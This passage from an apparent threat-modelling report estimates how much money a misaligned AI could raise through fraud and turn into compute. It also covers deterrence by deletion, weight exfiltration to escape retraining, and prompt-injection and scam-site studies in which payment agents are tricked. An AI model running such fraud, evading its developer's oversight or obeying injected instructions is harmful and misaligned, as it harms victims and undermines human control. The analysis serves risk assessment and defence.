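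An AI that relies on one network is also vulnerable if that network collapses. Amerhauser and Thill report that Huione, a Cambodian group whose services include payments and an online marketplace, had handled at least $70 billion in cryptocurrency transactions since 2021, though these may not all have been criminal. In May 2025 the US Treasury proposed cutting Huione off from the American financial system, and within days the messaging service Telegram banned thousands of accounts linked to the group. Huione says reports tying it to crime are false. A ring that loses such a supplier can ask old acquaintances for another, but an AI may not have such acquaintances.

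### What would deter an AI?

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* treats offenders as people who weigh what they could gain against the punishment they risk. In its simplest form, the crime is worth committing if:

G > p·F

G is the gain, p is the chance of punishment, and F is what the punishment would cost the offender. Suppose a fraud would bring in $1 million and the chance of being caught is 20%. Someone who considers prison and the loss of the money as bad as losing $6 million faces an expected cost of $1.2 million, and should stay honest.

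Prison adds nothing to F for an AI. Seizing the proceeds would cost it at most $1 million, and $200,000 on average, so seizure would deter the fraud only if the authorities could also take money the AI already had.

Deletion could be a much stronger threat, because an AI that no longer exists can't pursue its aim. If the AI values what it could still achieve at $20 million, a 20% chance of deletion is an expected loss of $4 million. Retraining that replaces its aim would be almost as bad for it. But if the AI expects its developer to replace it within a few months anyway, it may stand to lose only $2 million, and the expected loss falls to $400,000. An AI with little future is hard to deter, and so is one that expects other copies to carry on after the authorities delete some. Deleting copies would still stop them, even if the threat had deterred none of them.

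The AI's human partners can still go to prison, so the AI has to pay them a larger share to keep them honest. A partner might value next month's income at 95% of this month's if it were certain. With a 5% monthly chance that arrest ends the arrangement, δ is about 0.9 and the partner needs a 10% share. If the police raise that chance to 20%, δ falls to 0.76 and the required share rises to 24%. More arrests of money mules would therefore reduce an AI's income even if the police never found the AI.

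## Turning money into compute

Once an AI has paid its partners, it holds dollars or cryptocurrency, but most of what it might want to do next requires chips. Compute determines how many copies it can run, how fast they work, and whether it can train a new model.

A large model usually runs on several chips that serve many copies at once, so it is easier to convert money into copies by using the running cost than by counting chips. One model's maker reports a running cost of roughly a dollar an hour per copy. At that rate, $71 million would keep about 8,100 copies working day and night for a year, which is about as many hours as 34,000 full-time employees work in a year. The AI could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which helps when each step of a job depends on the one before.

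The fraud itself needs hardly any of this compute. Starting a conversation with 200 million people at half a cent each costs $1 million. An AI that spent $71 million on chips would therefore use nearly all of them for something else, and the danger would depend on what the copies of the AI running on them can do.

An AI that rents chips also needs a model to run on them. If its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) exist only on its developer's servers, it can't start a copy of itself elsewhere and could only run somebody else's model. That handicap is modest, because the best models anyone can download had trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models.

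### How far $71 million goes

One per cent of the FBI's fraud figure gives $142 million in receipts if k is 0.8. Suppose half of that, $71 million, goes on compute. This fits the earlier estimates if costs take 35% of receipts, the AI retains 95% of the surplus, and it spends about four fifths of what it retains on chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour:

$71 million / $2.50 = 28.4 million chip-hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 3,240 chips running all year.

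The $2.50 price is for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and is slightly low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for transactions in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers. The $71 million would rent about 2,960 chips at $2.74 and 2,300 at $3.53.

Prices also move quickly. The Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 rate on one trading platform rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September, apparently because companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to old ones. Newer chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, the same money would rent only 850 of them for a year. A B200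 does more work than an H100, but it's not obvious that it does three and a half times as much.

Analysts compare fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. The world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The figures for the two developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

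| Compared with | H100-equivalents | 3,240 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World, in operation at end of 2025 | 16 million | 0.02% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 0.19% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 0.27% |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, mid-2026 | 1.1 million | 0.29% |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre in China, November 2026 | 81,000 | 4% |

The Colossus 2 figure is a projection Epoch AI published in June, and it has held up reasonably well. The 81,000 in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at 7% of Colossus 2, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

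Big developers spend far more. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so $71 million would have covered about 16 hours of that spending. The AI's share of the world's AI compute would also shrink if its income stayed flat, since the total stock tripled in 2025. But 0.02% of the world's compute can still run thousands of copies, so a tiny share doesn't prove that the purchase is harmless.

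Buying chips looks cheaper than renting them. Epoch AI (2026) expects SpaceX's Colossus 2 to cost $58 billion at its planned full size of 1.82 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each. Renting an H100 at $2.50 an hour costs $21,900 a year, so an owner who built at that price would recover the cost in saved rent within a year and a half, not counting electricity and staff. But an AI wouldn't get SpaceX's prices. It would also need a building, a power contract and people on site, which would leave it as exposed to a police raid as a scam compound.

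### Why training is harder to buy

Copies that talk to victims or write software work separately, so it matters little whether their chips are in the same building. In training, by contrast, each chip works through part of the data, and the chips must then combine their results before any of them can start the next step. Because steps follow each other within seconds or minutes, slow connections leave expensive chips idle.

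The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. In training, an H100 typically manages about 40% of its peak speed, or 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. The AI's purchase would then come to:

28.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10¹⁴ ≈ 4×10²⁵ operations

The purchase would cover a twelfth of Grok 4's training run, which would cost about $870 million at the same rental price. Grok 4 is from 2025, and the compute used in the largest runs has grown roughly fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the purchase would cover about a sixtieth of a leading run from mid-2026.

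The fraud income would be too small to compete with the leading developers, but it would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which took an estimated 2×10²⁵ operations. There would be little reason to do this, because much better models are free to download. Further training of an existing model takes far less compute, so an AI could probably afford to adapt a downloaded model to its own purposes.

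Size also makes a large run hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading training systems with more than 100,000 chips, hardware costs in the billions of dollars and the power consumption of a medium-sized city. Renting 100,000 H100s for three months at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost about $550 million, and a seller would want to vet such a large customer thoroughly. By contrast, 3,240 chips would draw about 3.5 megawatts if they used as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) mostly covers sites planned for 100 megawatts or more, so outside researchers would be unlikely to notice the AI's chips. The company renting them out would be much better placed to notice them.

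Training on scattered machines might weaken this obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines cryptocurrency technology with AI, reports that companies have concentrated on showing that such training is feasible. A rigorous comparison with the cost of training in one place is missing. Until one exists, it seems safer to assume that scattered chips are worth less for training than the same number linked together.

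### From a wallet to a working chip

The calculation so far assumes that every dollar buys chip time at the market price. In practice, the AI needs a seller that is willing to deal with it and will accept its money. The seller must also have chips available to rent, and the AI must be able to keep its access to them.

Much of the money in investment fraud is cryptocurrency, which Qu and colleagues see as the natural currency for a self-funding agent. An agent has no legal identity, which makes ordinary banking difficult, but it can spend from a cryptocurrency wallet if it has the right cryptographic keys. Qu and colleagues note that some services already accept cryptocurrency for cloud servers or access to language models. New payment standards also let software authorise payments itself. One of these, x402, lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of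 an ordinary currency, usually the dollar.

Marino and Juels add that cryptocurrency payments generally can't be blocked or reversed, because no bank stands between the payer and the recipient. Payments can also run through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that release money automatically when set conditions are met. A supplier of compute might accept such a payment without knowing that its customer was an AI. But the contract would have to verify that the supplier had delivered, and a program on a blockchain can't directly check what a chip in a data centre is doing.

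Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to check identities, that stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and that the public record of transactions can help investigators trace a payment. They add that criminals still launder money with stablecoins, so these controls have limits. A more basic doubt is that cryptocurrency hasn't caught on much as a means of payment, according to a survey by Allen and colleagues that Juels co-edited. Allen and colleagues think it shows promise for agents because its fees are low and it doesn't presuppose a human owner, but they want evidence that it works better than the centralised alternatives.

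Qu and colleagues answer a related objection, that cloud companies and governments will keep such agents out, by arguing that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That may be right about whether a self-funding agent can survive somewhere, but it does little to show how much compute the agent could get. A handful of small sellers who take cryptocurrency may be enough to keep an agent running without having $71 million worth of chips to rent to it.

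Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Smaller companies also rent out chips, and the October price sample included 34 providers, but a customer refused by a few large firms would lose access to much of the market.

Rules on identity checks are less developed for compute than for money. US law requires banks to identify their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* still treats a know-your-customer scheme as something the government needs in order to enforce its existing policies on China. An analyst in late 2026 therefore shouldn't assume that every seller of compute must legally identify every customer.

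Compute sellers have their own reasons to ask who a customer is. Sanctions and export controls limit whom they may serve, and a customer who vanishes may leave an unpaid bill. Someone renting one chip for an afternoon may face few questions, but a $71 million order normally involves a negotiated contract, with a company that signs it and people who are accountable for it. If the AI needs a person to fill that role, it also has to give that person a share of the money.

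Even a seller willing to rent out chips may have none available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity for every type of chip had sold out in early 2026 and that customers who had chips wouldn't give them up despite rising prices. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that Nebius was raising its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026. When chips are this scarce, sellers can choose their customers and easily turn away one with no history.

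The last problem is keeping access to the chips. Suppose sellers close 10% of the AI's accounts each month, on average halfway through the month, and keep any prepayment. If the AI pays monthly and can always find a replacement, it loses 5% of its money. If it pays for a year in advance, it gets an average of 6.8 months' use and loses 43%. At March's contract price of $2.35 an hour, each hour it used would then cost about $4.14, compared with $3.72 for monthly payments at October's advertised rate, so the discount for a long contract would not make up for the closures.

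The table follows the $71 million through all four steps. Apart from the price, the assumptions are invented.

| Step | Assumption | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Money a seller will accept | A further currency conversion costs 3% | $68.9 million |
| A seller willing to deal | Sellers accept half of the AI's orders by value | $34.4 million to spend on chips, and as much again in unspent cash |
| Chips available | The AI pays the advertised median of $3.53 | 9.8 million chip-hours |
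| Continued access | Closed accounts cost it 5% | 9.3 million chip-hours |

The AI ends up with about 1,060 chips for a year, a third of the original 3,240. Refusals account for most of the shortfall, but unlike the other losses, they leave the AI with the money. The formula for chip-hours is h·A/p, where h is the fraction of its gains that the AI can spend on compute and p is the price of a chip-hour. Refusals lower h, and scarcity raises p. An analyst who has already counted laundering fees in c should include only additional conversion costs here.

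### When cash is worth more

The AI has many other uses for cash it can't spend on chips. If a shortage of accounts or payment channels is limiting its fraud, buying more of those will raise its income more than buying another thousand chips. A few hours of a person's work in a place where the AI can't act may be among the most valuable things it could buy.

Buying services can also be better than buying chips. If the AI pays another company for access to a model, it doesn't have to run one itself, but the provider sees its requests and may refuse them.

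Money can be saved for later, unlike an idle chip-hour. Suppose an AI mainly wants to avoid disappearing. Running ten copies at a dollar an hour each costs $87,600 a year, so $1 million would run them for more than eleven years at constant prices. Such an AI would need its first million dollars far more than its seventy-first, which would barely improve its chances of survival.

Constant prices are a big assumption. Between October 2025 and March 2026, rising contract prices cut the H100 time a dollar could buy by 28%. An AI that expects further rises has a reason to rent early, but renting early exposes it to the risk that the seller cuts it off.

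Agents have also been careless with money. Marino and Juels describe one that meant to tip somebody $100 worth of a cryptocurrency and sent $450,000 worth. Another sent $100,000 to an attacker who had injected a command into it. Not having a bank hurts the agent here, because nobody can reverse the payment. Both agents were weaker than today's best models, so these cases are poor evidence of how often a more capable AI would make such mistakes. But they do suggest that a large reserve in one wallet is less safe than it looks.

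### An AI that already has compute

This applies to an AI that has to pay for its own chips. An AI working inside a large developer may have little use for the money. One per cent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was about 11,900 H100-equivalents, nearly four times what the $71 million would rent for a year at $2.50 per H100-hour. Renting 11,900 H100s would cost $260 million a year, so an AI that could spend half its receipts on compute would need to take in more than $520 million a year from fraud.

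Developers also give AI systems more compute every month as part of ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. An AI that helps write the code to train its developer's next model has some influence over a training run that it could never pay for through fraud.

An AI working inside its developer has access to chips but doesn't control them. The developer decides what they are for, can inspect the work, and can stop it. If a misaligned AI wants to do something the developer would forbid, an hour on a rented chip may be more useful to it than an hour on one of the developer's. Running a fraud from inside would also risk its existing access for a comparatively small gain. If an AI steals compute, its income is a poor guide to how much compute it has.

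Money becomes more attractive to an AI that expects its developer to retrain or replace it. If the AI left with a copy of its weights, it could still use a wallet, but it would have to leave the developer's chips behind.

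## AI agents as victims

The formula still has no value for V, the income from defrauding AI agents, because no fraud series records these losses separately. The money an agent loses is its user's, and if the user notices and complains, the FBI files the loss under an ordinary type of fraud. The FBI's "AI related" label doesn't separate these cases either, because a complaint can mention AI whether the scammer used it to write messages or the victim used it to pay.

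An analyst therefore has to build V from its parts:

V = M·x·d·(1−r) − K

M is the money that agents spend in a year without a person approving each payment. The exposure, x, is the share of that spending that agents bring to sellers the AI controls, and the deception rate, d, is how often an agent pays once it reaches such a seller. Banks and platforms reverse a share r of the payments. K is the cost of the fraud, mostly advertising, websites and accounts for receiving money. V should exclude any loss that users report because L already includes it, though agents still handle so little money that the overlap hardly matters.

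### How deceiving an agent differs from deceiving a person

Many lies that work on people also work on agents. A fake shop offers a television it will never send, and an agent that believes the offer pays for it. But a scammer can't exploit an agent's loneliness, so the long emotional frauds behind some of the largest losses have no obvious equivalent among agents.

Agents also have a weakness that people don't share. A language model receives its user's instructions and the pages or emails it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are orders. A fraudster can therefore hide an order in a document, a technique called prompt injection. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published on 2 December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, gives a hypothetical example. A small business lets an agent pay routine invoices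 under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. The owner never sees the text, so no person has a chance to find it suspicious.

An agent can also lose money by accepting bad terms that it has read correctly, even with no hidden instruction on the page. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a site demanded a 200-rouble payment before it would release a 100-rouble bonus. The agent restated these terms correctly and paid. It had apparently taken the user's request as permission to accept any conditions the site set. A human assistant would probably have checked with the user first.

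### What agents do on scam websites

ScamWorld, published in November 2026, is the best evidence on d. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 scam websites in 26 languages, mostly from pages that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported. The sites, which include fake shops, rentals, investment schemes and phishing pages, run on the researchers' machines and only simulate payments. Each one shows a warning sign, such as a deposit that goes to a private account, before the agent can take the final step. About half of the original pages already contained all or part of such a sign, and the researchers added one to the rest.

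Wu and colleagues gave agents built on six models 377 ordinary requests each, such as buying a product or booking a rental, and started them on a scam site for each request. They counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, even if it had expressed doubts. In a separate run, they asked the agents whether each site was legitimate or a scam. They also built 53 legitimate sites for comparison.

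| Model | Fell for the scam | Recognised the scam when asked | Called a legitimate site a scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% |

The average deception rate was 22%, but it depended heavily on the type of scam. Agents fell for 28% of the scams designed to obtain a payment and only 2% of those designed to obtain passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. This difference lowers V, because a stolen password can expose everything in an account, while a single payment loses only the amount sent.

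When asked directly, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them, so most of their failures didn't come from being unable to recognise a scam. In 220 of the 492 deceptions, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Deceived agents that expressed concern usually said they continued because of the user's request, while agents that stopped often read the same kind of request as a limit on what they could accept.

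Wu and colleagues added one sentence telling three of the models that some websites may be scams and that they should check before paying or sharing details. The deception rate on payment tasks fell from 34% to 2%. Telling the same models that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect.

The warning also holds up some honest purchases. The three agents completed all 159 of their tasks on legitimate sites without it and 154 with it. If one site in a thousand is a scam, then over 1,000 visits the warning would prevent about a quarter of one fraud and hold up about 31 honest purchases, or roughly 130 for each fraud prevented. This is a minor inconvenience if the agent checks with its user in those cases, but a company that sells an agent as a way to save time may not accept even that. Having the agent judge every site outright would be no better, because at the six models'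 average false-alarm rate of about 4%, only one alarm in 44 would be correct.

The deceptions were also concentrated on certain sites. Of the 363 sites, 186 fooled none of the models and 13 fooled all six. If the models had failed independently at the rates in the table, about 80 sites would have fooled none, and probably no site would have fooled all six. Models from different companies therefore seem to share weaknesses. The hardest sites looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment.

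d could be well above 28% for a fraudster who learns from the results and soon abandons the sites that don't work. It could also be higher because many real scam sites show no clear warning sign before payment. ScamWorld's sites copy scams that criminals designed for people, and scams designed for agents might work better. On the other hand, the six models don't include the strongest ones available in late 2026. Wu and colleagues had no human comparison group, so we can't tell whether agents are easier to fool than the people who use them.

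### When agents trade with each other

An earlier experiment did test hidden instructions. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or contractors. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others inserted text disguised as a system instruction that told the customer's agent to choose them.

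Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of this manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. These results are over a year old, and such crude manipulation may now work less often. But the newer models in ScamWorld still fell for plausible offers, so a model that resists an obvious trick may still be fooled by a dishonest shop that looks ordinary.

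In Microsoft's market, answering quickly helped a business more than being honest. Buyers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage. A fraudulent seller run by an AI can answer immediately, and it may not need a better offer than its honest rivals if the buyer never compares offers.

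If agents buy repeatedly, they could protect themselves by avoiding sellers that cheat. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this with GPT-5.1 agents in a market that works like car repair, where the seller knows what is wrong and the buyer doesn't. Each buyer has a small or a big problem with equal probability. A cheap treatment solves only the small one, and an expensive treatment solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6. A buyer who always gets the cheap treatment at price p should therefore enter only if:

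0.5·10 − p ≥ 1.6

In games of 16 rounds, sellers instructed to maximise their own income almost always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher of their two prices. That price settled between about 4 and 6, above the highest price worth paying, which was 3.4. From the fourth round on, nearly all buyers bought anyway. They looked at whether prices were low and gave little weight to what the seller could gain by cheating.

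Sellers still cheated when buyers could recognise them from earlier rounds. The four buyers together earned $55 over the game, compared with $160 when sellers were anonymous and about $102 if all four had stayed out of the market. Sellers with no stated aim also cheated most of the time, but buyers did better when they could recognise them, so the effect of reputation is unclear. In single-round games, buyers were more careful and usually refused to deal at the high opening prices. When a rule in those games required sellers to solve the problem, every buyer entered the market, although sellers with no instruction to be fair still overcharged.

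A person who discovers a fraud usually stops paying, but the GPT-5.1 buyers kept returning to sellers that had cheated them. An AI might therefore be able to defraud the same agent several times before the agent's user intervenes.

Financial guarantees look more reliable than reputation. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online marketplace called TruthMarketTwin with GPT-4o agents. A seller made $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. In one version of the market, sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality and lose it if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a dishonest sale with a stake earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, so honesty earns more once p exceeds a quarter.

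The guarantees reduced counterfeit sales from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13% of transactions to 3%. They helped much less in a simulated price war, where there were 8.0 counterfeit sales, compared with 9.8 under reputation alone. Because the experiment used an old model and only five runs per condition, the results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. If agents dealt only with sellers who had staked more than they could gain by cheating, V would be close to zero, but platforms would have to require these stakes.

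### How much money agents control

Published data on shopping by AI agents mostly measure searches and attitudes, not payments. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that AI agents accounted for 2.5% of searches at the British retailer John Lewis in September, up from 0.3% a year earlier. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the share to about 21%, so any estimate of M goes out of date quickly.

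But few of these searches end with an agent paying on its own. Bain's *How card issuers and banks can avoid being shut out* reports that shoppers mostly use generative AI to research and compare products. According to Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent*, one in ten consumers are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. In a May 2026 survey for Visa, 23% of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. Some agents have probably begun buying, though. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which draws on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers, reports that UK merchants believe agents already buy on their sites.

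Payment systems built for agents haven't grown steadily either. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports a marked drop in transactions on the x402 payment standard, though incentives may have inflated the early numbers. OpenAI has also withdrawn a pilot.

Business payments could matter more than shopping. A shopping agent might spend $100 at a time, whereas the average loss from business email compromise is about $123,000, according to the FBI. If companies let agents pay large invoices, M could rise much faster than expected from the retail figures.

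The other unknown is how often agents reach a fraudulent seller. ScamWorld doesn't measure this, because each test begins with the agent already on the site. But it does happen. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed, fraudsters set up copies to catch its customers. RUSI reports that in June ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its answers to shopping questions. Browser filters catch only some scam sites. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing websites, with an average delay of 4.5 days.

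A fraudster can also buy exposure through advertising. Wu and colleagues document a fake ALDI shop that appeared in Google's top sponsored slot and offered a television for $86.53. At a deception rate of 28%, each visit from an agent asked to buy one would earn the fraudster about $24 on average, before any reversed payments. At 2%, it would earn $1.73. If advertising costs more per visit than the visit earns, the fraudster has to stop advertising, so a lower deception rate would probably reduce exposure too.

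### Who bears the loss

In September 2026, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, warned that shopping agents could increase scams and fraud. According to The Express Tribune, the banks said in their report that consumers don't know whether they will be protected or whom to contact if something goes wrong. The banks want sellers and payment firms to know when an agent is involved in a transaction. Such disclosure would also make it possible to count agents' losses separately.

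British law gives victims two ways to get their money back, and RUSI explains why neither clearly covers a payment made by an AI agent. Banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, but the business in the invoice example had authorised its agent to pay invoices. Since October 2024, banks must also reimburse many victims whom a fraudster manipulated into making a transfer. The rules define this as deceiving a consumer, but in the example the fraudster deceived only software.

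American banks are shifting the risk of using AI agents to their customers. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that from 24 November 2026, new Wells Fargo terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, even when the agent makes a mistake. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes similar changes at other major banks. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that some banks are trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts, and that lawyers expect court cases over how consumer protection law applies.

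Refunds that banks pay from their own funds don't count towards r, but liability still affects V indirectly. A bank that has to refund its customers has a reason to delay or block suspicious payments. If customers bear the loss instead, the bank has less reason to do so, but customers have more reason not to let an agent make payments. Terms like Wells Fargo's could therefore lower both r and M, and it isn't clear which effect on V would be larger.

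### What V might be

Suppose people in one large market spend $1 trillion a year online, roughly the scale of American online retail. If agents handled 2.5% of that spending, the same as their share of John Lewis's searches, and made the payment themselves for a tenth of what they handled, M would be $2.5 billion. The table assumes, using invented figures, that banks and platforms reverse 30% of payments and, in most rows, that $1 in every $1,000 that agents are about to spend reaches a seller the AI controls.

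| Situation | M | x | d | V before costs (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | $2.5 billion | 0.1% | 28% | $490,000 |
| Agents pay for 10% of online shopping | $100 billion | 0.1% | 28% | $19.6 million |
| The same, with a scam warning in every request | $100 billion | 0.1% | 2% | $1.4 million |
| No warning, and ten times the exposure | $100 billion | 1% | 28% | $196 million |

The first row is tiny compared with the $142 million in receipts from a 1% share of the FBI's fraud figure. Even if that row were ten times too low, V would hardly change an estimate for 2026. The last row exceeds $142 million, but it requires agents to bring $1 billion of spending a year to one fraudster's sites. Human fraud rings would want those customers too, and every fake shop needs accounts that can receive money without banks closing them.

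Most of the uncertainty is in M and x. The deception rate is 28% in the table and can't exceed 100%, so it can't quadruple, whereas the money agents control could grow 40-fold or more within a few years.

### One trick and one fix

Millions of people may use agents built on the same model, so a trick that works on one agent may work on most of them. Suppose a trick deceives 80% of the agents that encounter it. With M at $100 billion, exposure at 1% and r at 30%, it would earn the fraudster $560 million a year until the developer fixed the model. The total would be about $21 million if the fix took two weeks and $280 million if it took six months.

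A fix can protect every user of a hosted model at once, which no campaign to educate people could do, but people who run a downloaded model have to update it themselves. How much a fix helps depends on how quickly somebody notices the problem. A trick that deceives thousands of identical agents leaves thousands of similar records, but these help only if they contain signs of the deception. In ScamWorld, there were 220 deceptions where the agent had raised a concern and also written a message with its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared only in the agent's reasoning, so somebody who read only the messages would have missed it.

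Spending caps limit each loss even before anyone detects the fraud. NatWest's *Agentic payments* describes agents that act within preset permissions and limits. If every agent had a cap of $100 per purchase, a fraudster would need 100,000 successful deceptions to take $10 million. At a 28% deception rate, about 357,000 agents would have to visit, and the payments would give banks many chances to spot a pattern. But caps don't make agents more careful. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees or payments to private individuals.

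More precise permissions could help with that. Bansal and colleagues describe AP2, Google's open protocol for agents' payments, which uses cryptographically signed mandates. If a mandate named the recipient and the exact purpose, a request to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus wouldn't authorise a 200-rouble activation fee. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, raises the question of whether a central body should require agents to have an identity. A seller's agent with a verified owner would find it harder to disappear with the money.

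Caps and mandates protect only the users who set them. In an example from Marino and Juels, an agent loses $100,000 to an injected command. A fraudster who found 100 agents like it would make $10 million, as much as from 100,000 purchases at $100 each.

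## Putting the corrections together: is the fraud figure too high or too low?

One per cent of the FBI's fraud figure is $177 million a year. To judge whether a misaligned AI would earn more or less than that, it is easiest to start from the number of people it could get money from:

A = [n·v·k·(1−c) + V]·q

Here n is the number of paying victims in a year and v is the average loss per victim. Their product replaces L·u·e·s, so unreported losses, rivals and changes in the size of the market now matter only through their effect on n and v. The other symbols mean the same as before.

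### Two estimates

The table below is for a few copies of the AI with little money and no human partners. They can take only small sums, through wallets and accounts they can hold themselves. Figures marked "measured" come from records, complaints or surveys, all concerning frauds run by people. Those marked "inferred" are calculated from measured figures, and those marked "assumed" are invented.

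| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying victims a year (n) | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | Assumed |
| Average loss per victim (v) | $100 | $250 | $1,087 | Measured |
| Part that reaches the AI (k) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 | Low and high inferred, middle assumed |
| Costs (c) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Assumed |
| Income from AI agents (V) | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | Assumed |
| Retained share (q) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Assumed |
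| **What the AI keeps (A)** | **$76** | **$12,800** | **$1.3 million** | |

The two lower values for v come from a 2017 survey that the FTC cites. The median victim lost $100, and three quarters lost $250 or less. A few large losses would pull the true average higher, but a small operation would be unlikely to get those. The $1,087 value is the American average in the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's survey.

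The lowest k comes from Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scams cost victims S$410.6 million in the first half of the year and that police froze S$97.7 million, or 24%. Some of the frozen money had already reached accounts that scammers controlled, but it belongs in k here because they never got to spend it. Subtracting it again in q would count it twice.

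The next table is for thousands of capable copies that can pay launderers, payment services and other human partners.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying victims a year (n) | 2,000 | 7,000 | 70,000 | Low and middle inferred, high assumed |
| Average loss per victim (v) | $1,087 | $5,900 | $9,100 | Low measured, others inferred |
| Part that reaches the AI (k) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 | Low and high inferred, middle assumed |
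| Costs (c) | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Low and high inferred, middle assumed |
| Income from AI agents (V) | $0 | $300,000 | $5 million | Assumed |
| Retained share (q) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Assumed |
| **What the AI keeps (A)** | **$0.4 million** | **$16 million** | **$440 million** | |

Most of these inputs come from the leaked call-centre records. The smaller group found about 2,000 paying victims a year and the larger one about 7,000. The high estimate assumes an AI that matches ten of the larger groups combined. The records count money that had already arrived, so applying k to them mostly accounts for banks freezing a larger share of an AI's payments than of the call centres'.

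The number of accounts available to receive money, rather than the number of conversations, is likely to limit a large operation. This is why thousands of copies would find only as many victims as a call-centre group with 480 staff. If the AI found a way around that limit, the high estimate would be closer to the truth.

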